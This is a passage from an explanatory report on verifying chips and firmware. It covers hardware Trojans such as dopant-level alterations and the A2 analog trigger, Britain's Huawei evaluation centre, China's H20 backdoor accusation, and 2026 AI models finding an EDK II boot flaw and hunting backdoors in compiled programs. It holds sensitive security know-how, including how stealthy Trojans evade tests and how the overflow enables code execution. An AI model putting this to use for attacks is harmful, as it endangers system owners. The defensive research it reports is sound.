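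Better analysis of the old images found every change the blue team had missed, though it still raised false alarms. But no analyst can use vias to tell two cells apart if the vias are identical. The group expects this problem to get worse in newer chips. That expectation is plausible, but it rests on one 28 nm cell library where the problem was worse than in three older ones.

Designers can avoid the problem with little extra area or power. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five matching pairs from their 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. This helps with future chips whose designers want others to inspect them, but not with chips that already exist.

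### Scaling the comparison to an AI chip

The largest area in the study was about two square millimetres. A rough estimate for a current AI chip requires several assumptions:

- The chip consists of two pieces of silicon of 800 mm² each, not counting its memory chips.
- The preparation succeeds at the first attempt, and one microscope runs day and night.
- Each square millimetre takes as long as on the 28 nm chip, about 37 hours.
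- The inspector photographs only the lowest layer, as in the study.

Under these assumptions, the imaging takes about 60,000 hours, or just under seven years. The third assumption is too optimistic, because an AI chip has features much smaller than 28 nm. If the inspector needs three times the resolution in each direction, the microscope must record nine times as many pixels, which takes about 61 years. A hundred microscopes would take 25 days at the lower resolution or seven and a half months at the higher one, provided the silicon can be divided among them without damage at the cuts.

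Checking false alarms could take longer than handling the images. The improved method raised 91 false alarms on 1.47 million cells at 28 nm. If a chip with Rubin's 336 billion transistors has ten transistors per cell, the same rate gives about two million false alarms. At one minute each, a person would need 17 working years to check them. This estimate is probably too high, since much of such a chip is memory with a regular structure. A fast AI analyst could also take over this work.

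A government could afford a project of this size, so scale alone would not prevent it. The method may not work on the newest chips, although Dorschel and colleagues expect it to as long as the vias remain visible and still distinguish one cell type from another. Even then, images of the lowest layer would not show a change made only to the upper wiring. Inspecting each additional layer requires more preparation and another round of imaging.

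### The destroyed sample and the design files

This method destroys the chip it examines, so an inspector cannot use it on the chips that will run. The result applies to those chips only if they match the examined one. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could alter only part of a batch if the benefit justified the cost of a second set of masks, the stencils used to print circuits on silicon.

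Random sampling helps when many chips are altered. Suppose one chip in a hundred is altered and the examination never misses a change. An inspector who destroys ten chips to examine them has a 90% chance of finding no altered ones. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the inspector must destroy 299. If the foundry altered only the few chips meant for one customer, random samples from the whole batch would probably miss them all.

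Some methods leave the chip intact. X-ray imaging can show fine structures, but so far only when the X-rays come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon but shows much less detail.

The comparison also requires the layout, which the chip's designer normally keeps secret. Puschner's and Dorschel's groups both assume that the design itself is harmless. Their method can show that a foundry built what the designer ordered, but a buyer who distrusts the designer learns little from it. Apple's debugging registers and VIA's hidden core would presumably have passed the comparison, because they were part of the design.

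Without a layout, an inspector would have to photograph every layer, reconstruct the netlist and work out what the circuit does. A very capable analyst could help most with the last step.

### Altered doping

Chip makers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. The kind of doping determines how each part of a transistor behaves. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extending a 2013 conference paper) showed that someone at a foundry could change a gate's behaviour through its doping alone. For example, an inverter could be made to give the same output whatever its input. The change adds no transistors or wires, and every wiring layer looks correct.

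The group applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use such numbers as encryption keys. The altered generator still produces 128-bit numbers, but the attacker chooses how many of those bits are unpredictable. With 32 unpredictable bits, someone who knows the alteration has about four billion possibilities to try, which takes about four seconds at a billion per second. The numbers look random to anyone else, and the altered generator passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests.

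Probing and the four-chip method would probably both miss this. The numbers look random to a tester, and the electron microscope images show vias and the insulation between transistors, neither of which has changed.

Later work made altered doping easier to detect. In 2014 a Japanese group showed that an electron microscope can make differences in doping visible. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) concludes that detection, though possible in theory, is extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues likewise expect such images of an entire chip to be extremely expensive, since they would require more preparation, more microscope time and destroying more chips.

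An attacker who only changes doping must work with the existing gates, so adding a complicated trigger is hard. The change is therefore active much of the time, and ordinary tests are more likely to detect it. A random number generator is a good target because wrong output looks much like correct output.

### The analog trigger A2

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) shows how to add a trigger with very little extra circuitry. A conventional trigger that counts events needs hundreds of gates. The University of Michigan group replaced them with a single gate containing a few transistors and a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

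The capacitor takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the signal on that wire changes. In normal use this happens rarely, and the charge leaks away. If a program makes the signal change many times in quick succession, the capacitor fills up, and the gate switches the processor into its most privileged mode. When the program stops, the capacitor empties and the trigger resets.

Design software simulates either the digital logic or the analog behaviour, so the group could not fully simulate the attack and instead had a complete processor made with the trigger inside. An ordinary program written to produce the pattern could take control of the processor, while a varied set of test programs never set off the trigger.

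A2 is hard to find by analyzing logic gates alone, because a netlist represents signals as ones and zeros and can't show a capacitor slowly charging. Measuring a chip's power use doesn't help much either. According to Becker and colleagues, such measurements can typically reveal a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. On a chip like Rubin, even a ten-thousandth would be more than 30 million transistors.

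Comparing images of the chip with its layout would have a better chance of finding A2, because A2 adds a physical object in a space that should be empty. Puschner's blue team found all 16 added cells, even at 28 nm. The inspector would still need the true layout and would have to destroy one of the altered chips. Altered doping leaves almost nothing to see, but it is less well hidden from tests than A2 is.

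Matthew Hicks, one of A2's inventors, later worked on detecting such attacks while the chip is running. In *Designing and Defending Novel Ultra-stealthy and Controllable Design-time Analog-domain Hardware Trojans*, he proposed monitoring ring oscillators, small circuits that switch back and forth at a rate that depends on nearby electrical conditions. A change in that rate could indicate an analog Trojan. Monitoring them would check every chip without destroying any, but the designer has to include the detector, and a foundry that alters the chip could alter the detector too.

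Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to add circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a 2024 exercise in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, competed to secure layouts for a 7 nm process against a red team of three experts. Even the most heavily optimised layouts had weaknesses that the red team could exploit.

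## Governments inspecting foreign equipment: Huawei in Britain and Nvidia in China

Comparing a chip with its layout and reviewing unpublished source code both require the designer's help. Britain got such help from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ran the longest publicly documented inspection of a foreign company's products. In 2025, China demanded that the American company Nvidia explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia publicly denied that there were any. Neither the accusation nor the denial included evidence that an outsider could test.

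### A centre owned by the company it inspects

Huawei became a major supplier to British networks after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owns and funds the centre, but the centre's main duty is to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Staff generally need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

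A parliamentary committee asked in 2013 whether this arrangement was independent enough. A UK Government review concluded that the staff should stay within Huawei, mainly because this gave them full access to equipment, code and design teams. In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. All the board's members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the annual reports and the criticism in them.

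The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns. They noted that the head of Huawei's British company set the bonus of the centre's managing director and could use it to influence him. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2016 that it had accepted this risk as reasonable.

### Thirty-eight people and 39 products

The centre was small, with 30 staff in early 2016, 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of 2020. Security clearance slowed recruitment. Between April and December 2015, the centre received 359 applications and offered jobs to 12 people, eight of whom joined.

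The staff did two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, they examined one product by itself. They sent malformed data to its network interfaces, ran programs that search source code for typical errors, and used tools they had written for Huawei's products. In a solution evaluation, they rebuilt part of an operator's network in the laboratory, with the operator's real settings if possible, and attacked it. They planned about four of these a year. They chose products by how widely operators used them and how much damage an attacker could do, and put equipment for mobile masts first.

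Product evaluations rose from five in 2014 to 42 in 2019. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which took over the government's side of the work, wanted every relevant product evaluated at least every two years, and HCSEC met that target on average.

GCHQ never expected to read all the code. It had told the parliamentary committee that telecoms equipment contains more than a million lines, and that it was "just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of having found everything, according to the UK Government (2013). In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations with 38 people, or about one per person. To read a million lines in a working year, one person would have to read about ten lines a minute, with no time to test anything.

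The centre therefore relied on software to select what people should examine. Huawei delivered far more code than went into the final build, so one tool picked out the source files that contributed to a product. Others mapped the possible paths through a program or searched many products for the same weakness.

### Binary equivalence

Source code is useful to an inspector only if it is the source of the installed software. Binary equivalence means that the reviewed source code produces the installed binary (the compiled program), apart from differences that somebody can explain, such as a recorded time of compilation. In principle the check is simple:

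1. The vendor hands over the complete source code and the tools that it uses to build the product.
2. The inspector builds the product from them.
3. The inspector compares the result with the version that the vendor released.
4. The network operator confirms that its equipment runs that version.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that a delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016 and delivered the code again during 2017. The Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every new package contained more code than the old one, so the centre had been reviewing incomplete source code for about seven years.

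Having all the code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products from it. The company and the centre chose four products for a trial, and after much work they got one, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. No British operator could install that version because it depended on others that their networks did not have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) states that when the centre looked for the cause, it found source code and leftovers from earlier builds on many of the virtual machines Huawei used to build its software. These simulated computers should start out clean. Some compilers were long out of support, and some gave different results from the same source code or changed their output according to settings on the machine. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre and the NCSC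 decided that redesigning the whole build process would be better than continuing to repair it product by product.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight builds. This was progress, since it showed that inspectors had examined the software in those products. But each verification was a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. Huawei promised to provide equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

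The Board pointed out that equivalence does not show whether the code is good or secure. The two copies could also match because both contain the same hidden code, which would happen if the inspector used the vendor's own compiler and it had been altered in the way Thompson described.

### Inside a 4G base station

The most detailed public figures are for the software of Huawei's 4G base station, which connects phones to the network. The centre compared two major versions in 2018. Huawei intended the later one to include all its recent improvements.

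One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use for encryption. It often handles data from strangers, so its users need to install fixes quickly. A well-organised product would normally contain one copy of the library, or a few at most.

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
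| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Smaller fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

Huawei had clearly tidied up the later version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Anyone correcting a flaw in such a product first has to find every copy of the affected code, including files that Huawei's developers had modified.

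The centre also tested Huawei's use of functions that copy data in memory. Older functions do not check whether the data fits into the space reserved for it, so an attacker can exploit them to overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei's own rules required safer versions. On one circuit board that handles data from outside, the centre counted more than 8,400 direct uses of safe functions and roughly 1,200 of unsafe ones. For functions that copy text, about 22% of direct uses were unsafe.

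Some of the uses that looked safe were calls to unsafe functions, which definitions in the source code had given names containing "SAFE". The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice" instead of correcting it. The centre caught this partly because it had both the binary, which showed the unsafe functions, and the source code, which showed the misleading definitions.

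### How much was scale and how much was bad engineering

Any vendor's base station would have had far more code than 38 people could read closely, even if the code were well written. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the scale and complexity of Huawei's products one of the centre's greatest challenges, and said that analysts could not have examined them effectively without tools to scan everything.

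Other failures had little to do with the amount of code. A program of any size is hard to match to its source code if the compiler's output varies. The unsafe functions, misleading names and unsupported components all violated ordinary good practice, and in several cases Huawei's own written rules.

Bad engineering also created much of the code that the inspectors had to examine. In 2019 four British operators used five different versions of the same 5G base station. Huawei said that the versions belonged to one product line, but the patches between them were extremely large, and the centre had to analyse separate code for each operator. The hundreds of OpenSSL copies also added to the work, though to a lesser extent.

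Opacity in the usual sense was less of a problem than with Intel or AMD, because the centre had source code and could question the people who wrote it. But the missing code went uncorrected for years, and it could be unclear what a function did even when its name was readable. Access to source code helps an inspector greatly, but the vendor still has to keep it complete and in order.

### Limited assurance

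The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions were favourable until 2018. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) stated that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the Board said it could give only limited assurance, because nobody could trace the reviewed source code through to the software in use. It repeated that judgement in 2019 and 2020.

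Huawei's products had probably not become worse in the meantime, since the Board had reported gradual improvement in the code. But the inspectors had learned more about how Huawei built it, so the earlier conclusions were probably more confident partly because of what the inspectors had not yet discovered.

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC attributed them to poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. That judgement covers only the defects that were found, so there could still have been a planted one that nobody found. A deliberate backdoor can also look like a careless mistake. With so many ordinary flaws available, a Chinese intelligence service would have had little need to plant another, and other countries' services could have used the same flaws.

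Huawei rejected a report from the centre in 2016 that described many of the build problems. In 2018 it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The Board asked for a more specific plan to repair the 4G base station and extended the deadline. Huawei's plan mostly described its official procedures, and the NCSC and the operators found it unacceptable.

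Huawei had more success repairing individual products, though some problems remained. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband. Huawei corrected them in time but added a command that switched off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but had made no overall progress that year towards the quality the NCSC expected.

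### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

American sanctions made the centre's work harder. The United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019 and tightened the rules in May 2020, and Huawei began replacing American components. The centre expected to need more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence, which might have limited how many products it could cover. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them.

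The government then decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced binding orders to 35 operators. The first reason given in the notice designating Huawei was that the company is controlled from China, whose government Britain held responsible for cyber-attacks. Reviewing source code could not have changed where Huawei was controlled from, and Britain would have had to inspect every future update because any of them could contain anything.

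Inspection still mattered for the equipment that remained. The UK Government's draft orders allowed other Huawei equipment only if the centre had first received it and any information the NCSC requested about the tools used to produce it. But the public can no longer follow the results. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021, although work in Banbury continued. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

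### China's accusation against the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator published no technical findings. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

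US lawmakers had in fact made these proposals. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, because smugglers were bringing them into China. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a valid licence. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. These proposals gave a Chinese buyer reason to ask whether the H20 had such a function, but they didn't show that it did.

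A location check can work without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

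Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers would eventually exploit any secret access. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which a researcher soon found a flaw. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, and Nvidia also had an obvious commercial reason not to build one. But it is not evidence about the H20, because a company that had added a backdoor under a secret order would have issued the same denial.

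A week later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were hidden in the packaging or inside the servers and were separate from Nvidia's chips, so they do not contradict the company's statement about those chips. But even a truthful statement from a chip maker cannot cover everything inside a delivered server.

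Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. China was also promoting its own AI chips, so the security complaint may have served its industrial policy as well. Without technical findings, it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

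In December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. The same month, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software that could help locate its chips, and said that installing it was optional for customers. American rules issued in January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test H200s before they went to China. Later that month Reuters reported that China had approved the import of a first large batch. China accepted this newer chip from the same company and design generation without any public sign that it had resolved its question about the H20.

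### What the owner of an H20 can read

Since 2022, Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel. An owner can read this code, compile it and install the result, so binary equivalence is not a problem for this part of the driver.

The open code is only a small part of the software that controls the chip. Programs use the GPU through CUDA and other Nvidia libraries, and Nvidia releases the central ones only as compiled code. The kernel modules pass much of their work to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the chip that starts up and manages the rest of it. The GSP runs its own firmware, which Nvidia supplies with the driver as a compiled file of tens of megabytes. The open modules show which requests go to the GSP but do not contain the code that carries them out.

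An analyst can study the firmware file as outsiders studied Intel's Management Engine, and it helps that the GSP uses RISC-V, an open and well-documented instruction set. But the file is much larger than the Management Engine's firmware, and as with the Management Engine, a signature check prevents owners from running altered versions.

Other code is harder to reach. Separate security processors on the chip check the firmware before the GSP runs it, and they start from boot code built into the silicon. The circuits are harder still to inspect, because the Hopper design on which the H20 is based has about 80 billion transistors and Nvidia keeps the layout secret.

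Starting with the Hopper generation, Nvidia's GPUs can report signed fingerprints of their own firmware. An owner can use these to check that the chip is running a version Nvidia released. They don't help an owner who suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia wrote the firmware and designed the circuits that produce the report.

### What each side could have offered

The British inspectors had source code, vetted staff, a laboratory and access to Huawei's engineers, yet after eight years their overseers would still give only limited assurance. A Chinese owner of Nvidia's H20 chips has the chips themselves, some open driver code and Nvidia's denial that they contain backdoors. A Chinese inspector could therefore say much less about the H20 than the British could about Huawei's base stations, though this does not make the H20 more dangerous.

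Nvidia could have offered a similar arrangement, with a secure site where vetted Chinese specialists could read the GSP firmware's source code, build it with Nvidia's tools and compare the result with the signed file. It could also have documented the chip's debugging functions and explained which ones it permanently disables before sale. Sharing the chip's layout would have provided the strongest evidence about the circuits, because inspectors could have compared it with chips they chose themselves. Nvidia had reasons to refuse. Its designs are valuable, Chinese companies are trying to build competing chips, and American export rules would probably have blocked much of the transfer.

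China could have supported its accusation without Nvidia's help by naming a firmware version and publishing the commands that reveal the hidden function. Any laboratory with an H20 could then have repeated the test. Larin and colleagues did something similar when they described the undocumented registers in Apple's chips. A government may want to keep such a discovery secret to use it, but then it can't expect others to believe the accusation.

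Chinese engineers could also have run a simpler test by operating a group of H20s in a sealed network for months. A GPU has no internet connection of its own and normally reaches the outside world through the server and its network equipment. In a sealed network, nobody could send the chips a shutdown command over the internet, and if they kept working, they evidently did not need regular permission from outside during that time. The test would address remote tracking and remote shutdown, the two abilities the regulator named, but it would not rule out a function that waits for a later date or a secret pattern in the data.

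## AI systems reading firmware and compiled programs in 2026

The British centre's 38 people could not have read all the code in Huawei's products. By 2026, AI models could do much of this reading. Models at Google and Anthropic separately found a flaw that people had overlooked since 2008 in the boot firmware of most servers. Models have done less well with compiled programs. One model decrypted a manufacturer's firmware, but it used files that contained the key.

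### The EDK II flaw

Most manufacturers build their boot firmware from EDK II, an open-source implementation of the UEFI standard. The TianoCore project maintains EDK II, whose users include AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and Microsoft, according to Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*. EDK II has a driver for network booting, in which a machine loads its operating system over the network instead of its own disk. Data centres use this to set up many servers at once.

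During a network boot, other devices can send the machine error messages, for example to report that they could not deliver its data. The driver stores each message in a 504-byte field. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that the loop that copies the message miscalculates how much to copy and where to put the next piece. An oversized message therefore overwrites other parts of the firmware's memory.

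An attacker who sends such a message can always crash the machine and stop it from booting. To run code on it, the attacker must also know which build of the firmware it uses, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's researchers ran code on a test machine in a laboratory. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should have blocked it, was still on. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10 and published it as CVE-2026-97631.

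The attack works only while a machine is booting over the network, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the attacker must be on the local network. Servers that boot from their own disks are not exposed to it.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws reported by the models, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the suspect code before an engineer sees the result. An unreleased research model at Anthropic found the same flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. According to Faisal, the model flagged the copying loop and analyzed what would happen if an error message were abnormally large.

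Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. The company's researchers checked this work before the fix went to TianoCore. People probably also helped choose the target. TianoCore's advisory credits Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google and Alex Matrosov of Anthropic, a firmware specialist who had presented research for Binarly the same year.

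### How it lasted 18 years

Scale and opacity don't explain why people missed this flaw, because anyone could download the source code and the error is in one short loop. Developers had revised the code four times since April 2008. In November 2010 the faulty calculation spread to the part of the driver that handles IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Early news reports counted from that date and called the flaw 16 years old.

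Security auditors had reviewed the code as well. Other researchers had tried fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program many malformed inputs and watches for crashes. In January 2024, the disclosure of nine flaws known as PixieFail drew attention to the IPv6 code in the same networking package. Kershaw notes that the fuzzing projects that followed still missed this flaw. A fuzzer can expose it only by sending an oversized error message at the right moment in a network boot, so a test that focuses on ordinary network data could run for years without triggering it.

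The package, NetworkPkg, has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February TianoCore ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention. A list of maintainers from EDK II also includes requests for help with SecurityPkg and ShellPkg. The lack of a maintainer may explain why nobody caught the error in the last three of the 18 years. In the other 15, reviewers more likely missed it because they rarely think about error messages of a size that normal equipment never sends.

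Two companies found the flaw about four months apart, which suggests that any of the best models of 2026 could have found it. Faisal reports that Anthropic sees this as a warning, because other people with similar tools could have found the flaw too. Someone may also have known about it before 2026 and kept quiet.

### From the corrected code to the machines

Repairing the affected machines will take much longer than finding the flaw did. TianoCore added the fix to EDK II on 15 October, five months after Google's discovery, and published its advisory a week later. The companies had planned to wait until January so that manufacturers could prepare, but AMI published the fix early.

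ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. Counted from October 2026, that delay would bring this fix to many owners between April and October 2027, 11 to 17 months after Google found the flaw.

As with AMI's BMC flaws, the correction has to pass through every manufacturer before owners can install it. In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

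| Supplier | Status of the correction |
|---|---|
| EDK II | In the public source code since 15 October |
| Microsoft's Project Mu | In its release branches since 26 October |
| HPE | New firmware for several server lines, built in mid-November |
| Supermicro | New firmware for individual models, but only on request for many older boards |
| AMD | Refers customers to the makers of their hardware |

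Moore, who led the 2026 survey of BMC firmware, expects the flaw never to be fixed in machines that manufacturers no longer support. Owners of those machines can switch off network booting if they don't need it. By early December, ThreatRoundup knew of no attacks, but three public repositories reportedly contained code that exploits the flaw.

Anyone who inspects a server in 2027 will therefore need to find out which version of EDK II its firmware contains.

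### Thousands of findings and too few reviewers

The EDK II flaw is one of many that AI models have found in open-source code. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before wider release. It wanted them to repair important software before models with similar abilities became common. Anthropic thinks attackers might benefit more at first, and defenders in the long run.

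Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Corrected by the developers | 629 |

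The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic cautions against relying on this rate. The confirmed findings include previously reported flaws and flaws that developers are unlikely to fix because they hardly matter in practice. Reviewers also handled the most serious cases first, so the rate may differ for the remaining 31,590.

Six firms reviewed the findings. If the first 6,376 took them the whole year, the rest would take about five more years. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and has begun sending some findings to developers without an outside check. Developers are another bottleneck, since they have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks without human reviewers, but a person usually still has to judge a report of a flaw in ordinary software.

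The confirmation rate also does not measure how many flaws the models missed. Eclypsium discusses one example, Bad Epoll, a Linux kernel flaw that let a user gain higher privileges. Mythos did not find it, even though the kernel's source code is public and widely studied. Eclypsium adds that a model's record of its reasoning may still lead a human researcher to suspicious behaviour that the model did not recognise as a flaw.

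Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models work best on material like their training data, such as the Linux kernel, major browsers and popular open-source projects. If so, they should do worst on older embedded systems and the firmware of specialised devices. Much of the code in a server's hidden processors is of this kind, and most of it is available only in compiled form.

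### The BinaryAudit benchmark

The software company Quesma tested how well AI models can find a backdoor in a compiled program. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, called BinaryAudit. The researchers added backdoors to the source code of open-source network programs, compiled them and removed the debugging information. The programs included lighttpd, the web server that AMI builds into its BMC firmware, and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses to devices.

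Each model received the compiled program and free analysis tools such as Ghidra, but no source code. In most tasks, it had to determine whether the program had a backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it. In a few others, it received three programs and had to identify which ones had been altered. These tasks proved no easier, although the group had expected them to be because they didn't require an address.

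The programs had hundreds or thousands of functions, and a typical backdoor was about a dozen lines long. The group had made little effort to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models on 33 tasks. The best result rose quickly over a year:

| Model | Release | Backdoors found |
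|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |

The newest models in the ranking date from early 2026, so these figures probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 found 18% at its highest reasoning setting, far fewer than the older GPT-5.2-Codex. Reasoning time also matters a great deal, since GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% at its normal setting.

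In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in lighttpd within five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each of the program's libraries uses, and found that one library could run shell commands, the text commands that control an operating system. It traced this to a function that ran whatever command a visitor put in a certain part of a web request, and confirmed that the main program used that function. The function's name was still readable and contained the words "debug header". The model treated this as suspicious, but a careful attacker would have removed the clue.

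Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor in dnsmasq that the backdoor's designers called embarrassingly obvious. It let anyone run a command on the machine by sending dnsmasq a certain kind of network message. The model found the right function and identified that it ran a command, but mistook it for part of dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from and did not return to the function.

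Reading more code would not have prevented this mistake, because the model already had the relevant lines. An attacker could make the error more likely by making a backdoor resemble an existing feature. Grabowski and colleagues found that models generally struggled with such backdoors and with larger files.

### False alarms

The benchmark also included clean programs, and 28% of the models' answers on them reported a backdoor or another problem that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that dnsmasq would run any command entered in the setting for how long it keeps stored data. In the source code, dnsmasq treats that setting as a number and never runs it.

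Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. That false alarm rate is a serious problem for inspection because most programs have no backdoor. At those rates, on a network of 1,000 programs where only one has a backdoor, the model would raise about 170 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of finding the backdoor. An analyst who spent a working day on each alarm would need about eight months.

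GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms at its highest setting and found 46% of the backdoors. This is a better combination for an inspector, but the benchmark has too few clean programs to show how rare its false alarms are. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool should have a false alarm rate below one in 100,000. They would need to test about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm to have good evidence of a rate that low.

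False alarms were much rarer in Anthropic's open-source programme, where reviewers rejected about 6% of the findings. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different models and tasks. A suspected memory error is also easier to confirm than a backdoor, since a tester can often build the program and make it crash. Whether a command is a backdoor may depend on why a programmer put it there.

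The analysis tools also limited the results. The models could operate Ghidra and its free competitor Radare2 reliably, but those tools handle some programs badly. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50 MB web server written in Go and then gave incorrect results, while the commercial program IDA Pro produced usable code after five minutes. The group left Go programs out of the benchmark to test the models rather than the tools, but a complete inspection of a machine would have to include them.

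### An encrypted SonicWall image

Ordinary tools could read BinaryAudit's programs. The security company Bishop Fox gave a model something harder, an encrypted firmware image of about 120 MB. The image was for a SonicWall virtual appliance, a firewall that customers run as software on their own servers.

Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 decrypted an appliance's firmware image and recovered its complete software. The testers gave the model a one-line instruction and no description of the encryption. One of the company's senior researchers had already done the same work by hand, so the testers knew a solution existed.

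The testers also gave the model a decrypted copy of the files from a different version of the appliance, including the program that decrypts new images and the material needed to recover its key. Bishop Fox states that decrypting the image without these files would have been impossible. A determined attacker would try to get the same files from a working appliance, so the test was realistic in that respect.

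The testers helped the model twice. It spent a long time trying to reproduce a piece of software the manufacturer had included, until the testers suggested running the original. Later they asked whether it had tried a different setting for one of the encryption steps, and that question led to the answer. The testers concluded that the model had the technical knowledge of a senior researcher but did not reliably notice when it was stuck.

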